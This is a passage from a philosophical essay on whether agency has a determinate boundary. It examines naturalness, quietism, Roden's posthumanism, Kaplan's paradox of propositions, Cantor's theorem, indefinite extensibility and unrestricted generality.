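The same could be true of "agent". If guiding one's own movements were a far more natural property than its rivals, the word might have meant that all along, and people who denied that bacteria act would have been making the jury's mistake. Lewis measured naturalness roughly by how briefly one can define a property in terms of fundamental physical ones. Nobody can write such a definition of self-maintenance or of comparing options, so we can't tell which is shorter. If two of the candidates were equally natural and fitted our use equally well, Lewis's theory would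 imply that there was no fact about which of them "agent" meant.

### Agency as a summary

In 2026, SJ Beard started a debate on an internet forum with a post called *Agency is not a natural kind*. Beard defines a natural kind as a category that reflects how the world is rather than our particular interests. Such a category has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things possess to some extent.

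Beard models this view of agency on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit thought that if we knew all the physical and psychological connections between a person now and someone in the future, there would be no deeper fact about whether they were the same person. Beard thinks agency is similar. When we ask whether a system is an agent, we really want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" sums this up well enough for people, but it may mislead us about AI systems.

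One reader replied that if a natural kind is just a category that is useful in science, agency is as natural as many categories in biology. Another said that "agent" has several technical senses, and that a thing may be an agent in one but not another. A third thought that natural selection makes agency a natural category for creatures that can move, sense and handle things. These replies are compatible with one another and with much of what Beard says, because Beard and the readers mean different things by "natural kind", a term that Beard suspects doesn't name a natural kind either.

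The comparison with Parfit doesn't show that agency has no definite boundary. The word "water" also sums up facts about molecules, and there is no deeper fact about water beyond them, but it can still be definite that a glass contains water. Parfit needed a further argument to show that some questions about identity have no answer, so he described a series of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person. Someone could construct a similar series from a stone to a spider, but this would only show that agency is vague.

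Beard's practical worry is that people who treat agency as a natural kind come to think that every agent is developing towards some ideal form, usually one that maximises a single measure of value. That inference would be bad even if agency had an essence. The essence of gold is having atoms with 79 protons, but this doesn't make an impure nugget become purer. In reply to a reader, Beard agreed that claims about this ideal are about rationality rather than agency.

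### Doing without a theory

Quietists think we shouldn't expect a general theory of agency. They draw on Wittgenstein, who thought philosophical problems should disappear when we see what confused us, and on John McDowell, who distinguishes what enables a creature to have a mind from what having a mind consists in. Neuroscientists can discover which processes enable a woman to raise her arm on purpose, but quietists think this won't reveal what makes it something she did. On their view, we already explain that by saying she wanted to catch the waiter's eye, and there is no deeper explanation to look for.

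Quietists support this with a dilemma for anyone who tries to explain agency in purely physical or mathematical terms. An account that uses words like "goal", "function" or "success" assumes what it was supposed to explain, but without them it can't distinguish a failed action from a movement that was never an attempt at anything. Some definitions of agency do run into this kind of trouble. Barandiaran and colleagues think a starving cell fails by its own norm, but then a candle that runs out of wax should fail too, and we don't usually say that it does.

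But the dilemma works only if every physical account must fail to draw the distinction, and nobody has shown this. Kenton and colleagues' test, for example, distinguishes the mouse on the ice from the rock in the pipe. A quietist would say that to use the test, we must already know which adaptations are attempts and which are mere reactions. That objection seems fair for a hinge that swells in the damp, but less fair for the mouse.

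Even if the dilemma works, it rules out only explanations of agency in simpler terms. Anscombe gave a general account of intentional action without trying to reduce it to anything else, by describing when it makes sense to ask someone "Why?" Agency could also have a boundary even if there is no theory of it. Quietists allow that engineers might build a device that reliably detects agents without anyone having a theory of what agents are. If such a device can be reliable, there must be facts about which things are agents, at least in the cases where people have checked it.

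## Do all possible agents form a totality?

Even if a detector could correctly identify agents one at a time, we might be unable to gather every possible agent into a single collection, or to say anything informative that was true of them all. Some philosophers think that what is possible is too vast or too open for that. Agency might still have a boundary even if they are right.

### Three claims

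One way to sum up Roden's unbounded posthumanism is to say that there is no class of agents as such. That could mean at least three things:

- There is no set of all possible agents, where a set is a collection that counts as one object with definite members.
- No single theory covers all possible agents.
- For some possible beings, there is no fact about whether they are agents.

Only the claim about facts implies that agency lacks a determinate boundary, and its truth doesn't depend on theirs. The people in a village form a set, and one simple theory covers the tall ones, but "tall" is still vague. The truths about whole numbers also form a set, and on the usual view every statement about whole numbers is either true or false. Yet Kurt Gödel's 1931 work showed that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate implies all of these truths. So every case can have an answer even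 if no theory gives all the answers.

Roden denies that any theory of agency could apply to all agents. He also calls the concept of an agent maximally indeterminate, which comes close to saying that some cases have no answer. But he gives no reason to think that possible agents are too numerous to form a set. His hyperplastic agent would raise the same problem even if it were one of only ten possible agents. He also writes of "regions of posthuman possibility space", and in the essay excerpted by Synthetic Zero he places radical aliens "among the class of possible posthumans". His posthumans are agents by definition, so he can't object to classes of possible agents in the everyday sense of "class".

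Other philosophers do argue from size. If their arguments worked for agents, Roden might have support that he hasn't claimed.

### Eight propositions and three worlds

In 1995, the philosopher David Kaplan published a paradox about what people could think. It concerns possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Many philosophers identify a proposition, something a person can think or believe, with the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

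Suppose there are only three possible worlds, one sunny, one cloudy and one rainy. We can make a set by including or leaving out each world, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 propositions.

| Worlds in the set | Proposition |
|---|---|
| None | A contradiction |
| Sunny | It is sunny |
| Cloudy | It is cloudy |
| Rainy | It is rainy |
| Sunny and cloudy | It is not rainy |
| Sunny and rainy | It is not cloudy |
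| Cloudy and rainy | It is not sunny |
| All three | It is sunny, cloudy or rainy |

Kaplan then considers the seemingly harmless principle that each proposition could have been the only thing anyone was thinking at a certain time, such as noon today. Each world can have only one such proposition, so eight propositions need eight worlds, and there are only three. Adding five worlds doesn't help, because eight worlds give 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 propositions.

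With *n* worlds there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> propositions, which is always more than *n*. Georg Cantor proved that infinite sets also have more subsets than members. His reasoning applies directly to Kaplan's principle. Let *D* be the set of worlds in which people are thinking exactly one proposition at noon and that proposition is false. *D* is a set of worlds, so it is a proposition, and by Kaplan's principle there is a world *w* in which *D* is the only proposition anyone is thinking at noon.

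If *w* is in *D*, then *D* is true in *w*. But *D* contains only worlds where the one proposition people are thinking is false, so *D* is also false in *w*. If *w* is not in *D*, then *D* is false in *w*, so *w* meets the condition for being in *D*. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Kaplan's principle and the standard view of propositions can't both be right.

*D* is the thought that the one thing anyone is thinking at noon is false. The philosopher Sten Lindström points out that one can restate Kaplan's argument as a version of the Liar, the paradox about the sentence "This sentence is false". That suggests the number of worlds may not be the real problem. Uzquiano (2018) observes that one can derive the negation of Kaplan's principle in a simple system of logic, apparently without counting anything.

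Suppose that at noon everyone is asleep except one woman, and her only thought is that the one thing anyone is thinking at noon is false. If her thought is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. So she can't be thinking this, however many possible worlds there are. *Worlds and Propositions Set Free* (Bueno, Menzel and Zalta, 2014) concludes that there is no genuine paradox, because Kaplan's principle is false.

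Kaplan wanted to keep the principle because he thought logic shouldn't determine what people can think. It does seem odd that logic alone could rule out the woman's thought, when she only has to run a few words through her mind. According to Lindström, Kaplan preferred to divide propositions into orders, numbered from 0 upwards, and to deny that anyone can generalise about all of them at once. The woman could then think that the only order-0 thought at noon is false. This thought would be of order 1, so it wouldn't be about itself and no contradiction would follow.

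### Thoughts that nobody could have

David Lewis rejected Kaplan's principle in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) because of his theory of what gives thoughts their content. He thought what a mental state is about depends on its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it leads someone to do. For example, a woman believes it is raining if she is in a state that rain tends to cause and that leads her to take an umbrella when she wants to stay dry.

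Most sets of worlds follow no pattern. If we tossed a coin for every possible world and collected those for which it landed heads, we would expect no rule to describe the resulting set. Nothing a person did would be a better sign that she believed this proposition than that she believed some tidier one. Lewis concluded that nobody could think a thought with such a content, and that all but an infinitesimal minority of sets of worlds are like this.

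If he is right, every possible mind, human or not, has a limit. None could believe the coin-toss proposition or want it to be true, so no agent could act in order to make it true.

The limit depends on the theory of content behind it. Suppose a being stored the result of every toss in an infinite memory, and always did one thing in worlds whose toss had landed heads and another in worlds whose toss had landed tails. Its behaviour would fit the jumbled proposition, and might fit nothing simpler. Lewis would have to argue that such a being is impossible or that it isn't thinking the proposition. Failing that, he could say that only a few jumbled propositions are thinkable.

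Kaplan's argument shows only that some propositions could never be the sole thing anyone was thinking. Each of them might still be thinkable along with others. In the example with three worlds, a mind in the rainy world could consider all eight propositions together without contradiction. So the paradox rules out certain thinkers who have just one thought, and we need Lewis's theory of content to rule out the thoughts themselves. Likewise, some propositions could never be the only thing anyone wanted at noon, but an agent with many desires might want one of them.

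### How many agents could there be?

Kaplan's opponents, including Lewis, can accept that there is a set of all possible worlds, but Saul Kripke has given a reason to doubt it. He finds it reasonable to suppose that for every cardinal number there could have been exactly that many things. Cardinal numbers measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and there is no largest cardinal number. If Kripke's supposition is right, there are too many possible worlds to form a set.

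Similar reasoning applies to agents. Suppose all possible agents form a set with κ members, where κ is a cardinal number, possibly infinite. If any number of agents could exist in the same world, then 2<sup>κ</sup> agents could. Each of these would be a possible agent, and by Cantor's theorem 2<sup>κ</sup> is greater than κ. So some possible agents would not be in the set.

This argument depends entirely on the claim that any number of agents could have existed. Lewis held that, roughly, anything can exist alongside duplicates of anything else, "size and shape permitting". With that proviso, his principle may not support the claim, because agents with bodies need space and Lewis thought there might be a limit to how large a possible space could be. Alexander Pruss, in *Possible Worlds* (2001), maintains that there is no set of all possible worlds and considers how Lewis should respond. A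 limit that allows a space to hold one infinite number of agents but no larger number seems arbitrary, but that doesn't make it impossible, and nobody has shown that the number of agents could exceed every limit.

The argument also concerns the number of individual agents, so it would succeed even if they were all exactly alike. The number of kinds of agent may be very different. Yampolskiy's infinite set of minds, for example, is no larger than the set of whole numbers, because each mind is a program. If every possible agent ran such a program, the programs that agents run would form a set, however many individuals could run them.

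Kinds of beings seem to matter more than individuals for the boundary of agency. Two beings with the same structure, history and surroundings are either both agents, both non-agents or both borderline cases. An unlimited supply of further copies would make the collection of possible agents too large to be a set, but it wouldn't make any of them harder to classify.

### Always one more

The philosopher Michael Dummett calls an open-ended concept, such as "set", "indefinitely extensible". Given any definite collection of its instances, we can specify another instance that is not in the collection. But this description is circular if a "definite" collection just means one that we can't extend in this way.

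Stewart Shapiro and Crispin Wright avoided the circle by specifying the type of collection. In simplified form, they call a concept indefinitely extensible relative to a type of collection if there is a rule that, given any collection of that type containing only instances of the concept, finds another instance outside it. Adding the new instance must also produce a collection of the same type, so that we can apply the rule again.

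The concept "whole number" is indefinitely extensible relative to finite collections, since adding one to the largest number in any such collection gives a whole number outside it. It is not indefinitely extensible relative to sets in general, because there is a set that contains every whole number.

Ordinals are numbers that mark positions in a certain type of sequence, and they continue beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal after all the finite ones, and then ω + 1. For every set of ordinals, there is a first ordinal that comes after all its members, so no set contains every ordinal.

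| Set of ordinals | First ordinal after all its members |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 5 | 6 |
| All the even numbers | ω |
| All the finite ordinals, and ω | ω + 1 |

If there were a set of all the ordinals, there would be an ordinal after all its members. That ordinal would also be in the set, so it would come after itself, which is impossible. So there is no such set. This is the Burali-Forti paradox, named after Cesare Burali-Forti, who published a version of the argument in 1897.

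Yet it is completely clear what an ordinal is. In standard set theory, a set is an ordinal if it contains every member of its members and if, of any two different members, one is a member of the other. Mathematicians usually define 0 as the empty set, 1 as the set whose only member is 0, and 2 as the set whose members are 0 and 1. The set 2 meets the first condition because the only member of 1 is 0, which is also in 2, and it meets the second because 0 is a member of 1. The set whose only member is 1 fails the first condition, because 0 is a member of 1 but not of that set.

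For any set, there is a fact about whether it meets the definition of an ordinal. The definition therefore sets an exact boundary, even though no set contains all the ordinals. If possible agents did not form a set either, we could not infer that agency had no definition or that its boundary was indeterminate.

Dummett concluded that if a concept is indefinitely extensible, we can't assume that every statement about *all* its instances is either true or false. But this is a doubt about generalisations, so it gives us no reason to doubt that 2 is an ordinal or, likewise, that a spider is an agent.

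### Do agents outgrow every theory of agents?

To show that "agent" is indefinitely extensible in the way that "ordinal" is, we would need a rule that takes any set of agents and specifies an agent outside that set. Bertrand Russell's argument about sets suggests one. Given a set *C* of possible agents, imagine an agent who admires exactly those members of *C* who do not admire themselves. If this agent were in *C*, it would admire itself exactly when it did not. So it is outside *C*.

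This rule works only if, for every set *C* of agents, somebody could admire exactly those members of *C* who don't admire themselves. It needn't matter that some members of *C* don't exist, since people can admire characters in novels. But if *C* is infinite, the members who don't admire themselves may follow no more of a pattern than the worlds in the coin-toss proposition. Lewis would then say that nobody could single them out for admiration. So whether the rule works depends on how much of what is possible can be thought about.

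A less formal argument concerns theories rather than sets. In the discussion beneath the internet post *We are confused about agency*, the post's author suspects that no finite stock of concepts is enough to understand agency, because "agents invent theory, so agent theory keeps pulling more stuff into itself". If an account of agents should include the rules of probability because agents reason with them, it is hard to see why it should exclude more advanced statistics, or whatever statisticians discover next.

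This may be true of a complete account of what agents know and how they use it. Such an account would be endless, just as an account of readers would be if it had to include the contents of every book. But we can say what a reader is without summarising the books, and we could similarly say what an agent is without listing everything agents know.

A sharper version of the argument concerns a theory that tries to predict what every agent will do. An agent might read the theory's prediction about it and do something else. If such agents are possible, no theory that they can consult will predict all of them correctly. But Rice's theorem likewise shows that many questions about programs can't be answered by any algorithm, and it is still clear what a program is. Kenton and colleagues' definition could also cover the contrary agent without predicting its choices, since the agent would act differently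 if a different action were needed to defy the prediction.

One participant in the discussion thinks that a theory of agency has a core that needn't keep growing. The core includes whatever minds converge on over time and whatever they keep when they can alter themselves. For example, he thinks he could permanently decide never to torture anyone pointlessly, even if he transformed himself in other ways. If minds would tend to get rid of a feature, he thinks it is probably not part of the core. This test excludes passing discoveries and techniques, but it leaves almost nothing to say about a hyperplastic agent, which keeps only its hyperplasticity.

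The post compares agency to life. All living things are subject to the laws of thermodynamics, and most, perhaps all, carry genetic information in DNA, but they work in many different ways. The author expects much the same of agents and sees no reason to assume that one elegant theory covers every agent with limited time and computing power. Different theories might describe different aspects of what such agents do. A critic objected that a theory of limited agents ought to turn into the theory of ideal agents as we remove the limits. The author answered that a good theory would have to do this, but that this gives us no reason to think such a theory exists.

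That answer seems right. But a subject without an elegant theory can still have an inelegant one, which lists many mechanisms and the conditions under which each applies. It can also have plenty of clear cases without any complete theory. Biologists couldn't use a few principles to explain how all living things work, but they agree that an oak is alive and a brick is not, and they disagree mainly about a few cases, such as viruses.

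### More sets or more possibilities?

In *After Finitude* (2006), the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux uses Cantor's work to argue for a much broader conclusion, that the laws of nature could change at any moment for no reason. An obvious objection is that if they could change, they would have done so by now. When a die lands on six a thousand times in a row, we conclude that someone has loaded it. The constancy of nature might likewise show that something keeps the laws as they are.

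Meillassoux replies that we can reason this way about the die because its six faces give us a totality of possible results, and we can assign chances to these. To reason this way about the laws of nature, we would need a totality of everything that is possible. He thinks we are no longer entitled to assume that there is one, because Cantor showed that the set of a set's subsets is always larger than the set itself, so no set contains everything. Meillassoux says that the possible cannot be totalised, but his reply needs only the weaker claim that we aren't entitled to assume that it can.

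If he is right, the same should be true of possible agents, and any inventory of them might leave some out. But the die shows what is wrong with inferring more possibilities from more sets. Its six faces have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 subsets. One of these contains two, four and six, and we use it when we bet on an even number, but it is not a seventh way for the die to land. Cantor's theorem gives us more and more sets of results without adding to the six possible results.

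Meillassoux needs a principle to get from more sets to more possibilities. Kaplan's principle would work, because it provides a separate world for every set of worlds, but it seems to be false. Kripke's supposition about how many things could exist would also work, but it is not a theorem of set theory, so someone can accept everything Cantor proved and still reject it. Bueno and colleagues blame another paradox about worlds and propositions, which goes back to Russell, on using set theory to define worlds. If paradoxes like these come from the sets philosophers use to represent possibilities, we can learn little from them about the possibilities themselves.

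Meillassoux might not need to rely on size, since it can be unclear how to assign chances even when the possibilities form a set. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, about half the numbers in any long stretch are even. But if we list the same numbers with two odd numbers before each even one, as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, about a third are even. The set by itself doesn't make either proportion correct.

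The same difficulty affects claims about what *most* possible agents are like, such as the claim that most of them would be unrecognisable to humans. If there are infinitely many recognisable agents and infinitely many unrecognisable ones, this claim means nothing without a way to weigh possible agents against each other. Proving that all possible agents form a set wouldn't provide that weighting.

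### Talking about every agent

Perhaps possible agents don't form a set, which would raise another problem for the claim "All agents have goals." Philosophers often explain words like "all" as ranging over a domain, a set of things the speaker is talking about. If no set contains every agent, it seems nobody can talk about every agent.

Timothy Williamson, who also defends sharp boundaries for vague words, argued in his 2003 paper "Everything" that we can generalise without restriction. Part of his case is that the opposing view is hard to state. If someone says that whatever we generalise about, we always leave something out, her word "something" has to cover the things we supposedly can't generalise about, or else she hasn't said what she means. Kaplan's division of propositions into orders has a similar problem, because "Every proposition has an order" is a statement about all propositions,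 which the theory doesn't allow.

Williamson also denies that generalising about some things requires a set that contains them. We can talk about the ordinals, in the plural, and say truly that each has a successor, even if there is no further object that collects them all.

An opponent could replace her general thesis with a standing challenge. Whenever anyone claims to be talking about everything, she will try to describe something they have missed. This doesn't refute itself, because it is only a policy. It doesn't refute Williamson either, because he can reply each time that what she has described either doesn't exist or was already among the things he was talking about.

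Replacing sets with plurals doesn't rescue Kaplan's principle. In 2021, Salvatore Florio and Øystein Linnebo gave proofs of a version of Cantor's theorem that doesn't mention sets. Whenever there are at least two things, there are more ways to pick out one or more of them than there are things. With three worlds, for example, there are seven ways, which is too many for each to have its own world. So there is still some restriction on what people could be thinking, even if we can talk about all the worlds without forming a set of them.

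Roden also needs unrestricted generality, because his claim that no theory could apply to all agents is itself about all agents. If nobody could generalise about every agent, his claim would not make sense, so he can't defend it by denying that anyone can. He could instead issue a challenge of his own, promising that whenever someone proposes a theory, he will describe an agent it leaves out.

To meet his own challenge, Roden would have to show that each being he describes is an agent. Mathematicians can do the equivalent for ordinals because the definition stays the same and they can prove that each new ordinal satisfies it. So far, nothing settles whether the hyperplastic being is an agent, which makes it more like Waismann's strange metal than a new ordinal. If Roden could show that every theory leaves out something that is definitely an agent, no theory would cover all agents. But there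 would then be a fact about whether the concept applied to each of those omitted beings.
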